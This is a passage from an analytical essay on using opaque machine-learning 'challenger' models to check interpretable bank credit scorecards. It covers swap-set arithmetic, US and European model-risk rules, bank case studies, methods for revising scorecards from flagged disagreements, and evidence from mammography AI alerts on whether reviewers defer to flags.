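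The other practice is benchmarking. A bank's validation team, which checks models that other staff have built, trains a second model and compares its output with the official model's. The second model makes no decisions, so this is close to using an opaque model as a critic. The main difference is that validators judge the official model as a whole, before launch and at intervals afterwards, while a critic checks each decision. A benchmark can still flag groups of decisions, such as when it forecasts far more defaults among self-employed borrowers than the official model does.

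### How a comparison works

A fair comparison gives both models the same applicants and only the information the bank had when they applied. The applicants should come from a later period than the training data, because a flexible model can fit old records closely and then do worse on new ones.

The bank first compares how well the models rank applicants. Credit analysts often report this as a Gini coefficient or an accuracy ratio. Both equal 2 × AUC − 1, so random ranking scores 0 instead of 0.5. The bank then compares calibration, because two models can rank everyone in the same order while one forecasts twice as much risk as the other. With a fixed limit of 10 percent on forecast risk, they would refuse very different numbers of people.

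The last step is to find the swap set, the applicants the two models would treat differently. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) defines swap-ins as people the old model would refuse and the new one would approve, and swap-outs as the reverse. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and the bank's scorecard and an opaque challenger would each approve 7,000 of them. The table shows what would happen if everyone got a loan.

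| Group | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 6,400 | 190 | 3% |
| Only the card approves (swap-outs) | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| Only the challenger approves (swap-ins) | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Both models refuse | 2,400 | 480 | 20% |

The card approves 7,000 people, of whom 280 (4.0 percent) default. The challenger also approves 7,000, of whom 220 (3.1 percent) default. The whole difference comes from the 1,200 people in the swap set, since the two models agree on the other 8,800.

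Experian suggests that a lender can also use the gain from a new model to approve more people at the same default rate, or to keep the approval and default rates the same and choose customers who are more likely to take up the offer. In its illustration, a new model lowers the rate of bad accounts from 8.3 to 4.9 percent, or 34 fewer bad accounts per 1,000 loans, though Experian sells help with such changes.

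If the bank used the challenger as a critic and flagged every case on which the two models disagreed, the same 1,200 people would go to a loan officer. To outperform the current model, the challenger only needs its swap-ins to default less often than its swap-outs. But for its flags to be right, the swap-ins must also have a default rate below the bank's limit, and the swap-outs a rate above it.

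If the swap-ins actually defaulted at 12 percent instead of 5, the challenger's 7,000 loans would produce 262 defaults, or 3.7 percent, which is still below the card's 4.0 percent. But a bank that refuses anyone with a default risk above 10 percent would have been right to refuse those 600 people as a group, and half of the challenger's flags would waste the officers' time. So a lower overall default rate, the result lenders usually report for a swap set, doesn't show that a challenger would make a good critic.

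The bank's own records show how many of the swap-outs, the applicants its current model approved but the challenger would reject, went on to default. For the swap-ins, the applicants the current model rejected but the challenger would approve, the bank can only estimate a default rate unless it approved some of them anyway.

When models are tested on different groups of people, the differences between the groups can affect the results more than the differences between the models. *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring*, a paper in the Journal of Credit Risk, follows one scorecard from development to use. Among accepted applicants, its Gini coefficient was 36 percent in the development data and 48 percent after launch. Recalculating the development figure with a measure that allows for the swap set (the applicants whose decisions changed under the new card) gave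 45 percent. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from a change in who got loans rather than from the card.

The rise from 36 to 48 percent equals six points of AUC, which is more than the best opaque model's five-point lead over logistic regression in the 2026 loan benchmark. A bank that compared a challenger's score in development with its own card's score in live use could easily pick the wrong model.

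### The rules in the United States

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on managing model risk that had been in place since 2011. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), also known as SR 26-2, applies to the statistical models that banks use for lending, among others.

The guidance mentions "benchmarking to other models" as one way to check whether a model's design is sound, and suggests that for some models this may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. That advice suits an opaque model better than a points card, whose design anyone can evaluate by reading it. Benchmarking a card is useful instead for showing how much accuracy the bank gives up by keeping the card short.

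The guidance puts more weight on "effective challenge", defined as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts". Those experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. An opaque model can give them results to analyse, but it can't replace them. If a challenger's results differ from the card's for 1,200 applicants and nobody with authority asks why, the bank has not challenged its card in this sense.

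SR 26-2 also tells banks to consider the combined risk of their models, including the risk that shared data or assumptions make several fail at once. This is the problem of shared errors from the earlier arithmetic. A challenger trained on the same flawed records as the scorecard will agree with it in the cases where a warning would be most useful.

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, so a bank could satisfy its examiners without training a challenger model.

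The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a critic made of boosted trees but not a language model that writes objections to a scorecard, and the bank has to decide for itself what controls the language model needs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. It also withdrew the regulator's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, so American banks now have less official advice written specifically for scorecards.

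### The rules in Europe

European documents cover challengers in more detail, but mostly in connection with capital. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more. Large banks may estimate the risk with their own internal ratings-based (IRB) models if supervisors approve them. According to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025), such models produced about 60 percent of the risk-weighted amounts for credit at the large banks it supervises. An IRB model sorts borrowers into grades and gives each grade a probability of default. Its main purpose is to calculate capital, but banks also have to use the ratings in decisions such as loan approvals.

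The European Banking Authority develops common standards for EU banks. Its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) found that these banks' use of machine learning was limited and mostly supplementary. Its examples include "model challengers", which validators use as a benchmark for the standard capital model. This is the clearest official description of an opaque model that checks a simpler one but cannot change the result.

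In another of the EBA's examples, a machine-learning module analyses text about a borrower and can raise or lower the grade that the traditional model assigned. Like a critic, the module starts from the simpler model's answer, but it changes that answer itself, so a borrower's rating can fall without anyone having reviewed the case.

The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) reports that some industry respondents used or planned to use challenger models to test a model's robustness, question its choice of variables, and provide a benchmark before and after launch. They also confirmed that the results of such validation can be hard to interpret and its findings hard to resolve. A loan officer who receives an unexplained flag has the same difficulty. The EBA received only 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from them.

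The ECB published a revised guide to internal models in July 2025, with a new section on machine learning. The stated aim is to ensure that banks can explain such models adequately "and that their performance justifies their complexity". In the current version, issued in June 2026, the ECB (2026) asks validators to assess whether a model's complexity is justified and how stable its results are compared with other possible approaches. This version doesn't count logistic regression as machine learning.

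To meet this standard, a bank with a complex model needs a simple one to compare it with. This reverses the usual roles, since the readable model becomes the challenger and the bank has to justify using the opaque one. If the simple model performs nearly as well, the bank has a reason to use it instead. This fits Rudin's recommendation to train a black box first and then try to match it with an interpretable model.

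Banks face lighter demands when they use an opaque model as a challenger than when they use one to calculate capital. The ECB wants banks to apply its principles in proportion to where they use machine learning, and it lists "challenger tools" separately from modelling. But it also expects the validation team's procedures to cover any machine learning the team uses, so an opaque challenger is still subject to scrutiny.

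The guide also requires banks to record every override, which is a change that a person makes to a model's rating, much as a loan officer might change the card's decision after a flag. When the model uses machine learning with many inputs, the record should describe the information that the model lacked and explain why it mattered. The ECB also expects banks to measure, where they can, how much human judgement improves the performance of these rating systems, and to treat a large number of overrides as a sign that something may be wrong with the model. Anyone assessing a critic and its reviewers would want these figures, but the guide requires banks only to keep them, not to publish them.

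### A challenger that mostly agreed

*Machine Learning for Credit risk* (Di Biasi, Gnutti and colleagues, 2022) gives an insider's account of a challenger model. A large European bank had rebuilt the model that estimates how likely its retail customers are to default, and its validation unit had to check the new model before supervisors approved it. The new model combines scores from several modules, each covering one kind of information.

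The validation unit built alternatives to the four modules it considered most important, which covered customers' financial assets, past behaviour, mortgages and current-account cash flow. The unit regrouped variables, tried other time windows, changed how it drew the sample and added new indicators. It then combined its alternatives with the bank's remaining modules, using the bank's own method.

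The cash-flow module was the most novel and worked from individual transactions. The bank's version already used XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The validation unit also used XGBoost but varied settings such as the number and depth of the trees. It also trained each tree on a random subset of customers and variables, which should keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data too closely.

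After all this, the two models' ratings were mostly within one notch, or step, of each other. The challenger's gain in accuracy was "almost immaterial". Di Biasi and colleagues concluded that the result supported the bank's choices, which left no reason to change the official model.

This is weak evidence about opaque critics, because the challenger resembled the model it was checking. Both used machine learning, and in the cash-flow module they used the same algorithm on the same kind of data. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, and comparing them doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. The validation unit also chose its final challenger partly because it had fewer and more intuitive variables. Such a challenger is easier to discuss with colleagues, but it may miss the unexpected patterns that a critic is meant to find.

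The validators knew about this problem. They describe a trade-off between a full challenge, which would discard the bank's whole framework, and keeping the results comparable with the official model's, and they chose comparability. They were also short of time, because they had to learn the bank's model, run the standard tests on it and build a rival, all between the bank's preliminary and final applications to its supervisors.

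The published result is hard to assess because the tables contain illustrative figures, for confidentiality, so readers can't tell how many customers' ratings changed. A one-notch difference may be trivial for most people but still decide the outcome for someone near an approval limit. The authors worked for a bank, a university and a credit-information company, and the paper's full title includes the phrase "three successful Case Histories", so they were unlikely to choose a case that embarrassed a bank.

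Another of the three cases shows a comparison that did affect a model. A large bank wanted a new capital model for about 500,000 small businesses. It started from a version with traditional data and methods, and measured how much each addition improved the accuracy ratio:

| Addition | Further gain in accuracy ratio | Did the bank adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| New data, such as account transactions, with traditional methods | 5% | Yes |
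| Machine learning on the new data | 5% | Yes |
| Machine learning to combine all the modules | 1% | No |

The bank decided it didn't need the last gain because the earlier steps had improved the model enough. The ECB approved the model in May 2021. The comparison helped the bank decide how much complexity to accept, which is what the ECB now asks for in its guide. But the machine learning ended up inside the model that sets the ratings, so this was a successful contest between models and provides no evidence about using one as a critic of another.

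The table also shows that new data improved the model as much as a more powerful method did, which suggests that a good critic might draw on new data. A bank that builds a challenger from the scorecard's own columns gets only the gain from the method. A challenger that also uses account transactions might flag a decision based on information the scorecard lacks.

### Challengers without published results

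The EBA's consultation produced two more reports of challengers, both from trade associations. In one, *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* (2022), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) mentions a firm that used a convolutional neural network, a type best known for recognising images, to challenge a new model of default on unsecured retail loans. This may be the documented case closest in form to an opaque critic checking a simpler model. But the response doesn't give the network's accuracy, the number of customers on whom the models disagreed, or any change the firm made.

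The French Banking Federation's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* reports that its members rely on machine learning for challenger models. They didn't use sophisticated machine learning for the capital models, partly because it was hard to interpret and partly because they doubted that regulators would accept it. This supports the idea that banks will accept an opaque model as a checker when they won't let it set the result. The federation gives no results from the challenger models.

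A challenger model isn't necessarily opaque. AFME notes that machine-learning benchmarks are generally basic and easy to understand, such as decision trees with very few branches. Counting challengers would therefore overstate how often banks use black boxes to check readable models.

AFME also says that a significantly better challenger should ideally become the champion, but that the rules make this difficult. Even re-estimating a capital model's parameters may require the bank to notify supervisors or seek their approval, so AFME thinks it isn't feasible to update such models more often than every few years. A bank may therefore have to keep using its old model even when it knows it has a better one.

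That waiting period would be a sensible time to use the challenger as a critic, and doing so fits Evidently AI's exception for models that regulation holds fixed. Among the uses that firms would consider if regulators gave them more assurance, AFME lists the related idea of looking for structure in the errors that remain after the bank has chosen its model. In 2022 firms still hoped to do this, and AFME doesn't report that any had tried it.

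### Capital requirements at six French banks

The most detailed public figures come from a central bank study, *Return on Investment on AI* (Fraisse and Laporte, 2021), which examined loans by France's six largest business lenders. For each bank, Fraisse and Laporte used the Banque de France's credit register and confidential supervisory reports to build a logistic regression that imitated the bank's real capital model. They then trained several opaque models on the same borrowers, using data from 2009 to 2014, and tested all of them on data from 2015.

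They judged each model by its AUC, by whether neighbouring rating grades had clearly different default rates, as supervisors expect, and by its effect on risk-weighted assets. A bank's minimum capital is 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more.

The table gives averages for the six banks on the 2015 data. The last column shows the change in risk-weighted assets per €100 lent, compared with the logistic regression, under the most cautious of the paper's default estimates. The last row shows the standardised approach, which banks use when they have no approved model of their own.

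| Method | AUC | Neighbouring grades that clearly differed | Change in risk-weighted assets per €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 85% | – |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.85 | 78% | +€2 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.85 | 81% | −€2 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.86 | 82% | €0 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.86 | 72% | +€18 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 67% | −€5 |
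| Standardised approach | 0.78 | 46% | +€10 |

The opaque models ranked borrowers two to four points better than the logistic regression. Setting aside the random forest, Fraisse and Laporte consider the differences in accuracy too small to single out a best model. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.97 on the training data to 0.87 in 2015, and its grades were less stable. The logistic regression did better than any of the opaque models on the supervisors' test of the grades. This supports the view that a traditional model can be good enough for its purpose even when others rank borrowers slightly better.

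The paper's main finding is that, for each bank, at least one of the three neural networks reduced risk-weighted assets, by between €2 and €27 per €100 lent. On a €100 million portfolio, a €27 million reduction would lower the minimum capital by about €2.2 million. The paper concludes that neural networks give banks the strongest incentive to adopt AI for these models.

That range depends on choosing the best of three networks for each bank after seeing the results. As the table shows, no single design saved much on average. The network with three hidden layers reduced risk-weighted assets by €27 per €100 at one bank and raised them by €17 at another. A bank that had to choose one design in advance could not be sure of a saving.

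This work changed nothing at the banks. The researchers reconstructed the models themselves, and their comparison doesn't identify any loan that a bank had misjudged. It also covered only business loans, with default rates between 0.7 and 1.7 percent in 2015, so the results may not carry over to consumer lending.

The study exposes a problem with letting banks judge their own challengers. Gradient boosting and the three-layer network had the same AUC, but boosting would have raised risk-weighted assets by €18 per €100, more than having no internal model. A bank that owned both would have a financial reason to act on the network's results where they lowered its capital and to ignore the boosted model. Fraisse and Laporte assume that lower capital is the main reason a bank would adopt a new model. European rules partly guard against this by requiring supervisory approval for a model change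 that lowers the affected risk-weighted amounts by 5 percent or more. They offer less protection against a bank that quietly drops a challenger because its forecasts are unwelcome.

### How strong is the record?

Opaque models are now common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of 118 firms already used AI and that gradient boosting made up 32 percent of the uses they reported. The 32 percent includes uses such as fraud detection, so it doesn't show how many of these models check other models. The evidence that banks use challenger models comes mainly from the EBA's reports, the two trade associations' statements and the case from Di Biasi and colleagues. It shows that a number of banks use them, but not how widespread the practice is.

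There is much less evidence that challengers catch errors. None of these cases includes a report of a bank correcting a mistake that an opaque challenger found in a deployed model. The one challenger with a reported finding supported the model it was checking.

The challenger that agreed with its bank was too similar to the official model to test properly whether experienced modellers have already captured most of what the data contain, leaving a challenger little to find. A defender of scorecards could argue that the small differences in the French study suggest they have, but the 2026 benchmark found a larger gap on consumer and other loan data.

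Secrecy is at least as good an explanation. Supervisors' validation reports are confidential, and a bank gains nothing by announcing that its model misjudged thousands of customers. Errors that a challenger catches before launch may never appear in public documents. The absence of published successes is therefore only weak evidence that challengers fail, but a hospital or lender considering an opaque critic still can't cite banking as proof that the idea works.

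### What banks would have to publish

The easiest useful figure to get is the default rate among customers whom the scorecard approved and the challenger would have refused. A bank that has run a challenger beside its lending scorecard for a few years, without acting on the challenger's output, already has the data because it made the loans and recorded the outcomes. In the swap-set example, 90 of the 600 swap-outs default. If their true risk were at the bank's 10 percent limit, the bank would expect about 60 defaults, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 15 by chance. A count of 90 would therefore be good evidence that the challenger had found real errors.

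Once loan officers start refusing loans because the challenger model flagged them, the bank no longer learns whether those applicants would have repaid. The bank should therefore record the challenger's flags for a while before showing them to anyone. It should also publish the rule for raising flags before the outcomes are known.

Refusals cost more to check because they require a lending trial like the one described earlier. Approving a random 200 of the 600 swap-ins would usually be enough to distinguish a useful challenger from one that performs well in contests but raises useless flags.

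For a full assessment, outsiders would also need:

- the number of applicants both models scored, and how many fell into each part of the swap set
- whether the challenger used data that the card lacked
- how the challenger compared with the best readable model the bank could build, as well as with the card in use
- how many flagged decisions the officers changed, and how those cases turned out
- the errors that a check of randomly chosen unflagged decisions found
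- any changes the bank made to its card or its lending policy as a result

None of these items would reveal a customer's identity or a scorecard's formula. Banks may still be unwilling to publish them under their own names, but supervisors could publish them without naming the banks. Fraisse and Laporte have shown that a central bank can combine confidential reports with a credit register and publish results for "Bank 1" to "Bank 6". A similar study of real challenger models could compare the decisions those models flagged with what borrowers later did.

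## Can the critic's findings be built into the interpretable model?

When a loan officer approves an applicant whom the card refused, the officer corrects one decision but leaves the card unchanged. The next applicant with a single payment five weeks late gets the same nine points and is refused too. Her approval then depends on the critic flagging her file and on another officer reading it the same way. If the bank splits the card's late-payment line so that short delays add fewer points, everyone in her position gets the same answer without a review.

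Some corrections can't go into the card. If the officer phones an applicant and learns that her late payment was the bank's own mistake, that fact isn't in any column of the data and applies only to her. Revising the card makes sense when many flagged cases share something that the bank records for everyone.

### From flags to a revision

The bank first collects several months of flags, with the officers' decisions and reasons, and looks for a pattern. It then adds a variable to the card, moves a threshold, or adds an interaction, which is a line that applies only when two facts are both true. It tests the new card on borrowers whose records it did not use to find the pattern, then runs the critic again to see whether the flags have stopped.

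Software can help with the search. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) fits a small decision tree that predicts where two models disagree, and turns its branches into rules. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) also labels cases by whether two models disagree, but it can test features that neither model used. For example, an analyst can check whether the number of links in an email explains why two spam filters disagree. Neither method shows which model is right, so the bank still needs data on outcomes.

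### A joint effect that the card misses

Suppose a bank has repayment records for 4,000 past borrowers, 1,000 in each of four groups, from a time when it lent to nearly everyone. For simplicity, its scorecard adds up percentage points of risk. It starts at 1 percent and adds 8 points for high credit card use and 10 for a late payment. No scorecard that only adds two separate effects has a lower squared error for these borrowers.

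| Group | Actual default rate | Card's forecast | Critic's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| High card use only | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Late payment only | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| Both problems | 22% | 19% | 22% |

Late payment and high card use are much worse together than apart. The scorecard has no line for the combination, so it assigns some of the extra risk to people who have only one of the two problems. With a 10 percent limit on predicted default risk, it rejects everyone in the late-payment-only group, whose actual default rate is 8 percent. The critic flags all 1,000 of them, and a tree fitted to the flags would give the rule "late payment and low card use".

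The revised card starts at 4 percent and adds 2 points for high card use, 4 for a late payment, and another 12 if both apply. Its forecasts match all four default rates, and the flags stop. The card is one line longer, but an applicant can still check it by hand.

The bank then needs repayment outcomes for 1,000 new borrowers with a late payment and low card use. The revised scorecard predicts 80 defaults among them, and the old scorecard predicts 110. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about 17. Getting these outcomes may take a lending trial like the one described earlier.

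The bank should compare forecasts with outcomes in every group, including groups without flags, because a change can stop the flags and still make some forecasts wrong. For example, the bank could also have stopped the flags by cutting the penalty for a late payment from 10 points to 7. People with only a late payment would then get the correct forecast of 8 percent, but people with both problems would get 16 percent instead of 22. The critic would not flag that error because both figures are above the limit.

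In *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, Levy and O'Malley (2020) simulated a joint effect between two variables. With no joint effect, logistic regression was the most accurate model. As they made the effect stronger, logistic regression became less accurate, while tree-based models stayed about the same.

The reconciliation procedure described earlier also uses disagreement to correct a model, but it doesn't produce a card. The bank would have to run the critic to find out whether the correction applies to a new applicant. Roth and colleagues accept that the corrected model may be a different kind of model from the original. A bank that wants to keep its card readable has to describe in words the group of applicants the correction applies to, even if the description is only approximate.

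### Comparing a readable copy of the critic with real outcomes

Flags show where the critic disagrees with the card, but not how the critic uses a fact such as age across all applicants. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to find this out for black boxes in general. The method trains two additive models on the same people and columns. One, the mimic, learns to reproduce the black box's scores, a technique called distillation. The other learns to predict the real outcomes. Because each model has a separate curve for each column, an analyst can subtract one age curve from the other and see where they differ by more than chance.

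Tan and colleagues first tried this on scores they knew something about. One score for weapon searches assigns 3, 1 and 1 points to three facts, and the mimic recovered those numbers exactly. Chicago police say that one of their scores uses eight of the 16 available columns, and the mimic gave almost no weight to the other eight.

They then applied the method to COMPAS. The two models agreed closely on how the number of prior offences affects risk. But the mimic gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcome model put them among the highest. One possible explanation is that the data contain few people that young. Another is that COMPAS, like the loan card, handles joint effects badly, which would affect young people because youth interacts strongly with facts such as the type of charge.

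The mimic has to be flexible enough to show such a difference. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the work, Tan, Caruana and colleagues also tried linear models. These give age a single weight, and the difference for young defendants disappeared.

The mimic also gave African Americans a higher risk than the outcomes supported. This finding is less certain, because the mimic was typically off by two points on COMPAS's ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues found that the mimic and the outcome model tended to make their larger errors on the same people, which suggests that the public data lack a column that COMPAS uses. Rudin's reply to ProPublica therefore applies here too, because a mimic without that column may attribute its effect to race.

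A bank could compare both sets of curves with its own card. If the critic's mimic and the outcome model agree with each other but not with the card, the card probably needs changing. If the mimic differs from the outcome model, the critic may be wrong. The bank would have an advantage over outside auditors because it could train the mimic on every column the critic uses. But the outcome model would be least reliable for the kinds of people the bank refuses.

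### Using a black box to prepare a simple model

Other researchers use a black box to choose a readable model's inputs from the start, rather than to flag problems later. The EBA reported that European banks already use challenger models to check a model's choice of variables.

In *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) use a black box to choose where to divide numeric columns into bands. They vary one column at a time, record how the black box's average prediction changes, and divide the column where the prediction shifts. They also merge categories that get similar predictions. They then fit a logistic regression to the bands and merged categories. On German credit data, the method divided loans at 12 and 30 months and borrowers at ages 28 and 44.

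In the worked example, the regression went from 49 parameters to 25 while its AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.79. But that was one split of the data, and over ten splits the plain regression did better, at 0.79 against 0.77. Results on the other 29 datasets were mixed. The new features raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.86 on an electricity dataset, where the best black box reached 0.92, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.74 on a tic-tac-toe dataset. The method handles each column separately, so it can't find joint effects.

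Levy and O'Malley train a random forest and apply SHAP, which assigns each column a share of each prediction, to find the pairs of columns that matter most in combination. They then add those pairs to a logistic regression. On a dataset about interacting genes, this raised the regression's AUC from 0.47, about chance, to 0.85, which was higher than the forest's 0.80. On a diabetes dataset, both models already had an AUC of 0.83, and adding the pairs did not improve the regression.

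The gene result is an exception. Across 277 datasets, the forest's average AUC was about eight points higher than the plain regression's. The trend line Levy and O'Malley fitted to their results implies that the added pairs recovered only about one of those points on average.

In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used a black box to choose variables for two readable models. They trained XGBoost on LendingClub loans up to July 2015, ranked its 87 columns with SHAP, and gave the top-ranked columns to an explainable boosting machine and a penalized logistic tree regression (PLTR). PLTR is a logistic regression that also uses yes-or-no features from very small trees. They tested the models on later loans.

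| Model | Columns | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87 | 0.665 | 61.9% |
| XGBoost | 87 | 0.669 | 62.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 87 | 0.674 | 62.5% |
| XGBoost | top 20 | 0.664 | 61.9% |
| Explainable boosting machine | top 20 | 0.672 | 62.3% |

Schwartz and colleagues then cut the list to 10 columns, a reduction of 88.5 percent, and found that using more columns did not substantially improve the results. They plot these results without giving the numbers. The boosting machine did at least as well as XGBoost, and PLTR did worse than both. Adding up to nine pairs of columns to the boosting machine improved its results by at most 0.4 percent.

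This is good evidence that a short model is enough for these loans, as on the FICO data, but weak evidence that the black box contributed anything. XGBoost, which the researchers did not tune extensively, was less accurate than the readable boosting machine from the start. The boosting machine's own ranking had the same ten columns at the top, and logistic regression's had nine of them, so a lender could have found the short list without a black box.

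### When to stop revising

Each successful revision leaves fewer errors for the critic to catch. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the deployed model made 1,000 errors and the critic made 800, and both were wrong on 600 of the same cases. Suppose revisions remove 300 of the 400 errors that only the deployed model made, without adding new ones. The deployed model is then 93 percent accurate, compared with the critic's 92 percent. The number of flags falls from 600 to 300, and only 100 of those are correct, so precision falls from 67 to 33 percent. A reviewer who decides 80 percent of flagged cases correctly would have removed a net 280 errors in 600 reviews before the revisions, but would remove a net 40 in 300 reviews afterward.

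Continuing to revise the deployed model until the flags stop would make it worse. The critic is wrong in 200 of the remaining 300 disputes, and those can be ended only by copying its mistakes. The deployed model would then make the same 800 errors as the critic, and its accuracy would fall back to 92 percent.

The bank should therefore accept a revision only if it improves predictions on held-out records, which nobody used to train either model or find the pattern. Behzad and colleagues followed this rule when they tested the reconciliation procedure. They trained the models on 60 percent of each dataset, made corrections using another 20 percent, and measured the results on the rest.

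Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, set out a stricter test for schemes that invite outsiders to find faults in a model. Anyone who proposes a repair must name a group and supply a model that does better on it, because a high error rate may only mean that the group is hard to predict. The organiser multiplies the group's share of all cases by the reduction in its error rate, which gives the reduction in the overall error rate, and accepts the repair only if the result is large enough. If the minimum is half a percentage point, a model that starts with 10 percent errors can accept at most 20 repairs.

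Held-out data become less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries 20 useless revisions and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that an organiser can safely reuse the same data if participants learn only whether each revision passed. But for 1,000 revisions, a target of one point and a 5 percent risk of failure, their formula requires about 690 million records. A bank would do better to test a few well-motivated revisions, each on a new set of borrowers.

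Even revisions that pass can make a card unreadable. In the bias-bounty scheme, each accepted repair becomes a new rule at the top of a list, and the model behind that rule can be a black box. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly, since five facts form 10 pairs and 20 form 190. The bank should set a maximum number of lines before it starts and, once the card is full, add a line only by replacing a worse one. A short card also has less room for patterns that arose by chance.

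The limit on the interpretable model's length will leave out some real patterns that the critic can still use. Reviewers' time is best spent on flags based on these patterns, because the bank can't prevent the underlying errors and keep the model readable. If errors on a group persist whatever anyone tries, Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest collecting better data on that group.

Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, want to use complex algorithms to produce readable models that replace opaque ones. But a bank that dropped its critic after revising the card would lose a source of warnings when conditions change. In LendingClub's records, Tan and colleagues found that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. LendingClub's risk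 score reflected much less of this change, possibly because the company was slow to update it. A critic retrained as defaults came in could have flagged loans to mortgage holders while the score was still out of date.

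## Does the critic end up making the decision anyway?

If the bank can't turn a flag into a line on the card, the flag goes to a loan officer. If officers accept nearly all of these flags, the black box is making the disputed decisions and the officers are only signing them, but if they dismiss nearly all of them, the critic has almost no effect.

### Telling deference from judgement

The share of flags that reviewers accept doesn't show whether they are using their own judgement. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, the critic flags 600. A flag is right if the deployed model was wrong, so 400 of the flags are right and 200 are wrong. The table shows how many of the deployed model's 1,000 errors would remain after each of four possible reviewers had finished.

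| Reviewer | Right flags accepted (of 400) | Wrong flags accepted (of 200) | All flags accepted | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts almost everything | 380 (95%) | 190 (95%) | 95% | 810 |
| Dismisses almost everything | 20 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 5% | 990 |
| Accepts 60 percent at random | 240 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 60% | 880 |
| Judges each case | 320 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 60% | 720 |

The last two reviewers accept the same number of flags, but one leaves 160 more errors than the other. The bank can tell them apart only by calculating separate acceptance rates for right and wrong flags. The gap between the two rates shows what the reviewer adds to the critic. It is zero for the first three reviewers and 60 percentage points for the last. A careful reviewer would accept nearly every flag from a critic that was nearly always right, so a high overall rate isn't always a sign of deference.

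How often clinicians are right to override a drug alert can vary widely with the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts shown during prescribing, of which clinicians overrode 52.6 percent. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53 percent appropriate overall, but the share was 92 percent for allergy warnings and only 12 percent for warnings about kidney function.

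### Alerts in breast screening

The closest field evidence on opaque critics comes from breast screening, where the decision maker is a radiologist rather than an interpretable model. The studies therefore show how experts respond to an opaque critic, but not how well such a critic can check a scorecard.

The largest study is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's scans, and each could choose to use AI-supported viewing software. If either found something suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests.

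The software included what its makers call a safety net. A radiologist first read the scans without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist called them normal but the AI rated them highly suspicious, an alert appeared and showed where to look. The radiologist then accepted or rejected it. This is what happened among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software:

| Stage | Number |
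|---|---|
| AI rated the scans highly suspicious | 3,959 (1.5% of women) |
| Radiologist had called them normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 (48% of alerts shown) |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted about half the alerts, so they did not uniformly defer to them or dismiss them. The consensus conference was a further safeguard, stopping half of the cases that radiologists had accepted. Nine percent of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis, and Eisemann and colleagues conclude that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers.

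The study can't yet show whether radiologists accepted the right half of the alerts. Doctors found cancer after 19 percent of accepted alerts. If the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct just as often, there would be about 220 more cancers, and the radiologists would have done no better than chance. If only 2 percent of the rejected alerts were correct, the radiologists accepted about 90 percent of the correct alerts and 44 percent of the false ones. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

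The study also found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalls stayed about the same. This comparison is less direct evidence about alerts because the software also labelled clearly normal scans before anyone read them. Radiologists also chose case by case whether to use the software, so the researchers had to correct for severe selection bias. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

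A loan officer has less reason to defend the original decision than the radiologist did, because the card made it and the officer doesn't have to admit to a possible mistake of their own. But an officer who receives only a flag has nothing specific to re-examine, whereas the radiologist could look again at the marked spot.

### Why acceptance varies so much

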